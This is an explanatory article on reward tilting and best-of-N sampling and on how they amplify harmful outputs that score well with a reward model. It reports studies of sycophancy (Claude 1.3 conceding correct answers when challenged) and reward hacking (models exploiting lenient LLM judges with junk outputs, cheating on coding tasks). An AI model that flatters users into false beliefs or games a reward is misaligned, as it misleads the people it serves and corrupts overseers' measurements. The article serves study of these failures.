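# When a base model's harmful outputs also earn high proxy reward

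## What does it mean to tilt a language model toward a reward?

Reward tilting is a way of steering a language model without retraining it. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but makes responses more likely if a separate scoring model rates them highly, and less likely otherwise. This reduces bad output that scores low, which usually includes insults and gibberish. But the same adjustment makes harmful output more common if it scores high, as flattery and confidently stated fabrications can.

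A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. So for a given prompt $x$, the model defines a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over every possible response $y$. The base model is the model whose responses are reweighted. The name is a little misleading, because in most experiments the base model has already been instruction-tuned and answers questions like an assistant.

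### Where the reward comes from

The scores come from a reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which of the two is better, and train a network to output a single number $r(x,y)$ that accounts for the choices. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

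$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen. With a lead of one point, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a lead of three points, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of four is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

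The score is a proxy reward. The true reward is what people actually want measured, such as whether a medical summary is accurate, and usually nobody observes it at scale. Part of the gap is noise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite early preference-collection projects in which two annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. Random disagreement tends to average out over a large dataset, but the model learns the biases that labelers share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that labelers may pick the longer response because it looks more helpful, and may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. The choice of pairs matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response in the data is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach refusals and formatting but not subtle truthfulness.

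For some proxies, a developer writes a rubric and prompts a language model to grade responses against it, without using pairwise data. The algebra below requires only a number for each response, so it applies to both kinds of proxy.

### The tilted distribution

Tilting multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales so that the total is one:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

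The number $\beta$ is the tilt strength. At $\beta = 0$ nothing changes; as $\beta$ grows, reward counts for more and the base model's own habits for less. (Some authors write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here, so that their large values mean a weak tilt.)

Tilting multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{\beta(r - r')}$, where $r$ and $r'$ are their scores. At $\beta = 1$, this factor equals the Bradley-Terry odds that people prefer the first response to the second. As $\beta$ grows, a moderate majority preference among the labelers quickly becomes a lopsided output distribution. Suppose the reward model predicts that people would choose a flattering answer over a frank one three times in four. Tilting at $\beta = 1$ then triples the odds of the flattering answer against the frank one, and tilting at $\beta = 2$ multiplies them by nine.

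Why the exponential, and not some other increasing function of reward? The usual justification is that it solves a natural optimisation problem. Take any candidate distribution $q$ over responses and measure how far it has moved from the base model by the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Now look for the $q$ that maximises

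$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

that is, expected reward minus a charge for moving, at a price of $1/\beta$ per unit. The proof that $\pi_\beta$ is the answer is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a complete version. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilt gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \pi_\beta(y) - \log \pi(y) + \log Z\right]$. Put this in place of $r$ in the objective, and the terms in $\log \pi$ cancel, which leaves

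$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The left-hand term does not depend on $q$. The right-hand term is never positive and reaches zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser. No other distribution at the same distance from the base model achieves more proxy reward. The theorem does not show that the tilted distribution is optimal for true reward.

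### Training toward the same target

Developers also use the objective above when they fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues showed that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. With the penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which they interpret as a Bayesian update with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. Training and sampling are then two ways to approximate the same target, and either can go wrong because the target is bad or because the approximation is poor. The harmful outputs discussed here are part of the target, so a better sampler would reproduce them more faithfully.

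Training and sampling share a target, so experiments on trained models are partial evidence about what sampling will do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO, a standard training algorithm, approximates the tilt when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, and real runs may satisfy neither condition. PPO can also lose whole families of responses that the target contains. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run once the model has moved a set distance, and a run that stops early need not produce an exact tilt. So if a behaviour becomes more common after training against some reward, that is decent evidence that tilting toward the reward would also make it more common, but rather weak evidence about how much.

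### Three ways to sample

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model because it sums over every possible response. Samplers use a limited number of draws instead.

The simplest method, best-of-N, draws $N$ responses from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. $N$ controls how far the output distribution moves from the base model, as $\beta$ does for a tilted distribution, but the distance grows slowly with $N$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound of $\log N - 1 + 1/N$ on the KL divergence from the base model, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them, it does not in general match any tilted distribution. In a toy case with three possible outputs, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling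 for Model Alignment* (2025) found that it fell short of the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence until the number of draws reached about 50.

Soft best-of-N also draws $N$ responses, but it picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. With $\beta = 0$ this is the base model, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it becomes ordinary best-of-N. With $\beta$ fixed and $N$ growing, it converges to the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining KL divergence by $\sinh^2(\beta/2)/N$, so stronger tilts need many more draws for the same guarantee. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 1,300 draws at $\beta = 4$ and about 550,000 at $\beta = 10$.

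Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the reward while responses are being generated. It keeps a population of partial responses, extends each by a token or a block of text, weights them, and then resamples the population in proportion to the weights, so that promising beginnings are copied and weak ones are dropped. Reward models usually score finished responses, but the right weight for an unfinished one depends on the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over all the ways the base model might complete it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train an extra network to estimate this look-ahead value. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, instead estimate it by averaging over a few trial continuations, and use the estimate to decide whether to replace weak duplicates in the population.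 Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that if the estimate's step-to-step error shrinks in proportion to one over the length of the response, the computation needed for accurate sampling grows polynomially with length instead of exponentially.

Tilting can improve a model's results without changing its weights. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues reached 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and beat a reinforcement-learning method. But tilting favors whatever outputs the reward scores highly. Zhao and colleagues used it, among other things, to deliberately draw undesirable outputs from a pretrained model for safety testing.

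### What tilting can and cannot bring out

Tilting multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tilting. Every harmful output of a tilted model was therefore already a possible output of the base model. This guarantee is weak on its own, because language models give some tiny probability to nearly any string of tokens, but the sampling methods used in practice strengthen it. Best-of-N can raise the probability of a given response at most $N$-fold, and methods that choose among $N$ finished draws can only return one of those draws. Their outputs are mostly text that the base model would occasionally have written anyway.

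A response can be harmful or harmless and can earn a high or low proxy reward, so there are four kinds of output. For example, a user might write that a certain vitamin cures influenza and ask how much to take. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, with one response of each kind.

| Response | Kind | Proxy reward | Base model | Tilt at β = 1 | Tilt at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
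| Corrects the belief kindly and gives useful advice | Harmless, high reward | 1 | 50% | 55% | 39% |
| Corrects the belief in one curt line | Harmless, low reward | 0 | 35% | 14% | 4% |
| Warmly confirms the belief and makes up a dose | Harmful, high reward | 2 | 10% | 30% | 57% |
| Insults the user | Harmful, low reward | −2 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Tilting nearly eliminates the insult, as intended, and mean proxy reward rises from 0.6 to 1.15 and then to 1.54. Someone who tracked only the insult's share and the mean reward would conclude that the model was improving, even though the share of harmful responses rises from 15% to 57%. The discussion below focuses on responses like the one in the third row, which are harmful and earn high proxy reward.

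"Harmful" has to be defined broadly for this to make sense. It covers dangerous instructions and abuse, but also misleading people by endorsing a false belief, inventing a fact, or arguing well for something untrue. Researchers in this area commonly use a similarly broad definition. Aminian and colleagues list factually incorrect responses alongside toxic ones among the things alignment should prevent. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy (endorsing or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) as a safety problem, because in medicine or law it can confirm an unsafe belief. Harm depends on the prompt as well as the response. "Yes, you're right" is harmless when the user is right, so Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the belief in the prompt is false.

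In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) tilted a real language model in a setting small enough to compute the result exactly. The model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The experimenters allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so $Z$ is a sum of two terms. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting at $\beta = 4$ toward the scores of a judge, which was the same language model under a different prompt, raised that rate to 37.7%. The experimenters had written a preference for agreement into the judge's prompt, so this result confirms the arithmetic but does not show how reward models trained on ordinary human judgments score such answers.

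## Why does tilting pick well-rewarded harmful outputs first?

In the vitamin example, each kind of output had a single score, so it was easy to see which would spread. Scores vary within a real behaviour. Some flattering answers score well and others badly, and a tilt acts on all of them at once. Shapira and colleagues worked out which property of the whole group determines whether it grows. They had sycophancy in mind, but the result holds for any behaviour one can label. A little more algebra also gives the order in which harmful behaviours appear as the tilt gets stronger.

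### When a behaviour becomes more common

Fix a prompt. Let $g(y)$ equal 1 if response $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the behaviour's frequency under the base model. Tilting gives each response the weight $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and divides by $Z$, the base model's average weight. The new frequency is therefore

$$p_\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[g\,e^{\beta r}]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta r}]$$

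Subtracting the old frequency, $p = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$, leaves a covariance on top:

$$p_\beta - p = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

$Z$ is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{\beta r}$ among the base model's responses. Shapira and colleagues prove this as their first theorem, and it holds exactly at every tilt strength.

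Evolutionary biologists use the same identity. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) writes the change in a population's average trait as the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus a term for changes in the traits themselves. Under tilting, $e^{\beta r}/Z$ corresponds to relative fitness, and the second term is zero because tilting changes how common each response is but not the response itself.

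For a weak tilt, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the formula simplifies to

$$p_\beta - p \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(g, r) = \beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, meaning the mean reward of responses that show the behaviour minus the mean reward of those that do not. If the gap is positive, a sufficiently weak tilt makes the behaviour more common. How weak is sufficient depends on how widely the scores spread within each group, and the theorem puts no number on it. Over a whole set of prompts, the average covariance decides the direction. A behaviour can grow overall while shrinking on most prompts, if it grows a lot on the rest.

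The exact result is easier to use in terms of odds. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the responses that show the behaviour, and $m_0$ the average over those that do not. The first group's total weight after tilting is $p\,m_1$ and the second group's is $(1-p)\,m_0$, so

$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

New odds equal old odds times the ratio of average weights. (Shapira and colleagues build their correction on this ratio: they lower the scores of agreeing responses by just enough to bring it back to one.) In percentage points, the same result reads

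$$p_\beta - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the base model shows the behaviour half the time, and close to zero when it nearly always or nearly never does. If the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is 8, a behaviour with a base rate of 30% rises to 77%, one with a base rate of 2% rises to 14%, and one with a base rate of 0.01% rises to only 0.08%.

At moderate tilts, a base model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification. Shapira and colleagues conclude this without the limit to moderate tilts, which is too strong because the ratio $m_1/m_0$ can grow exponentially with $\beta$ while the factor $p(1-p)$ stays fixed. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.1% under the base model and always scores two points above everything else, a tilt of $\beta = 3$ multiplies its odds by about 400 and raises its probability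 to 29%.

### A harm rate that falls before it rises

Harmful outputs differ in kind, and treating them as one behaviour can be misleading. Suppose that for some prompt the base model produces flattering falsehoods 2% of the time, open abuse 10% of the time and harmless answers otherwise. The reward model gives these outputs +2, −2 and 0 respectively. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards imply a predicted 88% chance that a person would choose the flattering falsehood over the harmless answer.

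| Tilt strength β | Flattering falsehoods | Open abuse | Harmless answers | All harm | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 88.0% | 12.0% | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 3.8% | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 14.2% | 1.3% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 0.1% | 44.6% | 55.4% | 1.10 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, total harm has dropped by about a fifth, but flattering falsehoods have nearly tripled. Their share of all harm has risen from a sixth before the tilt to 60%. Tilting harder removes the remaining abuse, but so little is left that falsehoods increase by more than abuse decreases. The overall harm rate can therefore fall while the share of well-rewarded harm grows, and the only way to notice is to count each kind of harm separately.

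Harmful outputs have an average reward of −1.33 and harmless ones 0. This negative gap wrongly predicts that tilting will keep reducing harm. Weak tilts do reduce it, but $m_1$ averages an exponential, so the outputs with reward +2 count for more as $\beta$ grows. Total harm reaches its minimum of 9.2% near $\beta = 0.4$ and is back at 12% by about $\beta = 0.8$.

The turning point follows from a lemma in the appendix of Shapira and colleagues. The rate at which a behaviour's frequency changes with $\beta$ is its covariance with $r$ under the tilted distribution at that $\beta$. So a group of outputs gains share while its average reward is above the current average for all outputs, and loses share once it is below. In the example, the base model's average is −0.16, so harmless answers also gain share at first. Increasing the tilt raises the average. At $\beta \approx 0.4$ it passes zero,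 the average reward of the harmless answers, and they lose share from then on.

### What "first" means

Now take two harmful behaviours that both earn high rewards. One has base frequency $p_1$ and reward $r_1$. The other is rarer, with frequency $p_2$, but earns a higher reward $r_2$. After tilting, their shares are proportional to $p_1 e^{\beta r_1}$ and $p_2 e^{\beta r_2}$. Setting these equal gives the tilt strength at which the rarer behaviour catches up:

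$$\beta^* = \frac{\log(p_1/p_2)}{r_2 - r_1}$$

Below $\beta^*$, the behaviour that is more common in the base model remains more common after tilting. The formula implies that at tilt strength $\beta$, a behaviour that starts out ten times rarer than another must earn $2.3/\beta$ more points of reward to become equally common. A behaviour ten times rarer than flattery therefore needs to score 2.3 points higher at $\beta = 1$, but only 1.15 points higher at $\beta = 2$.

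Suppose flattering falsehoods again make up 2% of outputs and earn reward 2, one output in a million is a strange string with reward 5, and everything else scores 0. The string is 20,000 times rarer than the falsehoods but scores three points higher, so it becomes more likely than them once the tilt strength exceeds $\log(20{,}000)/3 \approx 3.3$.

| Tilt strength β | Flattering falsehoods | Strange string | Everything else |
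|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.0001% | 98% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.01% | 87% |
| 2 | 52% | 1% | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 8% |
| 3.3 | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| 4 | 11% | 89% | 0.2% |

As the tilt grows, flattering falsehoods become the model's most common output long before the strange string is likely enough to matter. "First" therefore refers to the order in which harms appear, and doesn't imply that the tilt favours common behaviours as such. Under the exact tilted distribution, the highest-scoring output always dominates eventually, however rare it is under the base model.

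Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a toy case with five possible outputs and no language model to show how much the frequency of a scoring error matters. In one version, the proxy overrates two poor outputs that make up 3.5% and 0.5% of the base distribution. As tilting increases, average true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, because a good output with a 16% share also scores well. It then falls to 0.40 at $\beta = 20$ as probability shifts to the overrated outputs. In the other version, the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and true reward falls from the start.

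The crossover formula also applies to the two poor outputs. The rarer one has the top score, 1.00 against 0.92. Because its score is only slightly higher, it would not overtake the more common one until $\beta \approx 24$. At $\beta = 20$, the more common one is still ahead by 47% to 33%.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so its version of the result replaces $e^{\beta r}$ with a function of rank. Let $U(y)$ be the reward quantile of response $y$, meaning the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher. If $y$ is one of the $N$ draws, it wins when the other $N-1$ all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$ if ties never occur. Any of the $N$ draws could have been $y$, so its total weight is $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. This gives the exact identity that Shapira and colleagues prove:

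$$p_N - p = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

Tilting makes a behaviour more common if the behaviour correlates with a high power of the reward quantile. As $N$ rises, this power puts more of its weight on the top of the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 draws, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the base model's outputs by reward. A reward model can therefore be accurate on most of the other 99% and still select badly.

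The extreme case is a behaviour that always outranks everything else. Best-of-N then returns it whenever it appears among the draws at all, which has probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Best-of-N can only return an output it has drawn, so the probability that it returns a behaviour with base rate $p$ is at most $1 - (1 - p)^N$. For a 2% base rate, this ceiling is 27.6% at $N = 16$ and 86.7% at $N = 100$. For the one-in-a-million string, it is 0.01% at $N = 100$ and reaches 50% at about 690,000 draws.

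Gui and colleagues derive the same expression by assuming that a reward model is flawed only in the top fraction $\delta$ of its ranking. They show that the flaw can change the average true reward by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^N$ times the range of that reward, where $N$ is the number of draws. The flaw has almost no noticeable effect until $N$ is around $1/\delta$, so finding no problem at 16 draws is weak evidence that there will be none at 1,000.

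Reward models sometimes give identical scores, and in the three-group example everything within a group ties. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives the weight for that case. If $F$ is the probability that a draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, the weight on $y$ is

$$\frac{F^N - (F^-)^N}{F - F^-}$$

For a group of tied responses, the numerator is the group's new share. With $N$ draws, abuse, which is at the bottom of the ranking and has a 10% base rate, falls to $0.1^N$, while flattering falsehoods, which are at the top and have a 2% base rate, rise to $1 - 0.98^N$. Two draws reduce the total share of harmful outputs from 12% to 5%, which would probably please a developer. With seven draws the total is 13%, almost all of it flattering falsehoods.

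Under best-of-N, only an output's rank and frequency matter, so the size of its reward lead has no effect. In the first version of Wahi's example, the rarest output has the top score by a small margin. Under tilting, that small margin kept it in second place up to $\beta \approx 24$, but under best-of-N it moves ahead at about 138 draws. A very large margin doesn't help a rare output either, so the strange string would still need 690,000 draws if its reward were 500 instead of 5.

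Limited sampling also affects draws from the tilted distribution. At $\beta = 4$, the exact distribution gives the strange string 89% probability, but a soft best-of-N sampler with 1,000 draws per run would include it among the candidates in only one of every thousand runs. The sampler would keep returning the common, well-rewarded failure even at values of $\beta$ well above the point where the exact distribution starts to favor the rare one.

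### Does the ordering hold in real training runs?

The closest test comes from reinforcement learning, which only approximates a tilt. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as judge and sole source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept junk as a correct answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted 14 junk patterns in the model's fine-tuning data at different rates. Before each run, they calculated what they call a pattern's exposure, which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

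The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that pattern in six of these runs, and frequency alone in two. In five runs, that pattern ranked highest on neither measure.

The tilt formula gives the same ordering when the tilt is strong. If the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a pattern that it accepts with probability $a$ has an average weight of $1 + a(e^\beta - 1)$, which is close to $a\,e^\beta$ for large $\beta$. The pattern's share is then proportional to $p \times a$, which is its exposure.

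Lyu and colleagues also saw something like the crossover. In four runs with only two planted patterns, they had made the commoner pattern the one that the judge accepted less often. It won first every time. In three of the runs the better-accepted pattern later replaced it, and in the fourth the better-accepted pattern had vanished from the model's outputs before it could. (Nothing vanishes under an exact tilt, but with a finite number of samples this is to be expected.)

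The planting is an important limitation. The original model produced junk of this kind in 19 of about 175,000 answers, and control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore supports the ordering among behaviours that a model already shows at a noticeable rate, but does not establish how often such behaviours occur in base models without planting.

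Other training results are less clear-cut. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems and recorded when cheating reached half of all attempts. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected how long it took. This is compatible with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who compared flaws within a single run, where those settings are the same for every flaw.

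*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a case that is harder for the theory to explain. The base model had learned several styles of solving mathematics problems from different datasets, and reinforcement learning amplified one style, usually the most accurate, at the expense of the others. But when the experimenters doubled the amount of one dataset in pretraining, reinforcement learning amplified that dataset's style instead, even though the base model's mix of styles had barely changed and another style was more accurate. Initial frequency and average reward evidently do not always determine what training amplifies. Sampling from a fixed model involves no learning, so the theory should fit it better.

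### How preference data create the gap

So far the scores have been a given. The reward gap itself comes from the comparisons on which developers train the reward model, and Shapira and colleagues trace it there for agreement with a user's false belief. If both responses in a pair agree with the user, or both correct the user, the labeler's choice carries no direct information about how agreement compares with correction. The informative comparisons are mixed pairs, with one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correcting response $y_0$. The paper condenses them into one number:

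$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\!\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random draw from the base model's agreeing responses and $y_0$ is a random draw from its corrections. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference in their scores. If Bradley-Terry describes the labelers exactly and the developers have unlimited data, then $B$ is the reward gap.

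Tilting can turn a mild bias toward agreement into a large one. If labelers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward gap is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Tilting at $\beta = 5$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6.

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win nearly all mixed comparisons and still have a negative gap. The gap is an average of log-odds, which have no lower limit, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so flattering that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09.

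A negative gap of this kind offers very little protection. Tilting removes the grovelling and amplifies the tactful agreement, just as it replaced abuse with flattery in the three-group example, and by $\beta = 0.1$ agreement is already slightly more common than in the base model. The opposite reversal is also possible if a few corrections score exceptionally high. The mean gap is therefore an unreliable test for a mixed group, and a separate gap for each recognisable style of agreement would be more informative.

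Real labelers do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fitted model's average error on mixed pairs, in probability, and every true and fitted probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the probabilities stay between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the deduction is 0.22. A uniform 56% preference for agreement is then enough to guarantee a positive gap. If the probabilities range from 1% to 99%, the deduction grows to 2.0, and the guarantee needs a preference of about 89%.

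The paper also gives an example in which the fitted reward gap has the opposite sign to $B$. One agreeing response beats a correction 98% of the time, that correction beats a second correction 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing response 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Across the four responses in the example, $B$ is +0.32, but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07.

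Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers may favour agreement with a falsehood because it feels more supportive of the user, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second explanation is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

Under either explanation, the bias favors whatever stance the prompt takes. Collecting data from equal numbers of users on both sides of a dispute would not cancel it, because the reward model could learn to agree with each user. When Shapira and colleagues scored answers with public reward models, roughly 30–40% of the prompts that pushed for a false answer had a positive gap.

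## Do reward models prefer agreement and flattery to the truth?

If 30–40% of prompts have a positive reward gap, corrections score higher on average than agreement on the other 60–70%. So reward models usually score the truth above agreement, but they do the reverse on a large minority of prompts. Researchers disagree about how much of this preference for agreement comes from the people who judged the training data.

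### The Claude 2 preference model

Much of this work goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). Most of the team worked at Anthropic and had access to something outsiders rarely see, the reward model that the company had used to train Claude 2, its assistant at the time. (They call it a preference model, which is the same thing.)

The team tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the feedback was a natural place to look for the cause of this sycophancy.

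The team took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworker comparisons. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression used these labels to predict which response the worker chose. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, though tilting at $\beta = 5$ would turn that small advantage into a more than threefold change in the odds.

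For a more direct test, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels based on how likely Claude 2 was to call them true. The preference model scored three kinds of reply: a bare denial such as "That seems wrong to me", a paragraph explaining why the user was wrong, and a paragraph arguing convincingly that the user was right.

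The sycophantic paragraph outscored the bare denial for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually lost to the explained correction, but still won 45% of the time at the hardest level.

The 95% figure compares a full paragraph with a single sentence, so a reward model that simply likes substantial answers would produce much the same number. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it also favours the sycophantic side, in a different way. The experimenters generated 4,096 sycophantic paragraphs for each misconception and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The result is therefore relevant to strong selection for reward, but it probably overstates the average reward gap between sycophantic paragraphs and corrections. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the 266 statements may be true, and any such statements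 are likely to be in the hardest group.

Crowdworkers made the same comparison between explained corrections and sycophantic paragraphs, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so loyalty to their own stated beliefs can't explain their errors. They also had instructions not to look anything up. More likely, they didn't know the answer and found the falsehood convincing, a problem that more judgments from the same kind of worker would not fix.

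### What best-of-N did to three kinds of sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues also used the preference model for selection. For each prompt they drew 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not harmless, and let the preference model pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three behaviours:

- feedback sycophancy, where the model praises an argument more when the user claims to like it;
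- answer sycophancy, where the model's accuracy shifts with the belief that the user has voiced;
- mimicry, where the user attributes a poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the mistake, although it can name the right poet when asked.

Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell under best-of-N sampling, and the team reports no such fall for feedback sycophancy. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the same preference model. In a second training run, with an older 52-billion-parameter model and its own preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose and mimicry showed no clear trend.

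So mimicry decreased when the preference model selected among samples and increased when it guided training. The covariance result from the previous section allows this, because the direction of change depends on the base model's responses and the prompts as well as the reward, and the responses and prompts both differed here. These opposite changes also mean that "sycophancy" is too broad a category to have a single reward gap.

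A preference model can still be biased toward sycophancy even when best-of-N selection with it reduces sycophancy. For comparison, the team built what they call a "non-sycophantic" preference model by adding a short exchange before each conversation, without changing the weights. In the exchange, the user asks for truthful answers regardless of their own opinions, and the assistant agrees. Selecting with this version consistently gave less sycophantic responses than selecting with the ordinary one. The network evidently had the information it needed to rank truthful answers higher, but its scores under ordinary prompts did not fully reflect it.

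The shortfall was largest in a test with a deliberately bad base model. The experimenters instructed the helpful-only model to argue for each misconception, drew 4,096 responses and selected one. The Claude 2 preference model reduced sycophancy on average, but on the hardest misconceptions it still selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which takes a truthful response whenever one exists, would have done so only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

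### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues studied the same question in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took prompts from the test set released by Sharma and colleagues, in which the user either hints at an answer or challenges one the assistant has already given. They had a language model write 128 responses to each prompt, 64 under instructions to support the user's stance and never correct it, and 64 under instructions to put factual accuracy first and correct the user where necessary.

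The figure of 30–40% of prompts comes from comparing the average scores of the two groups. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes.

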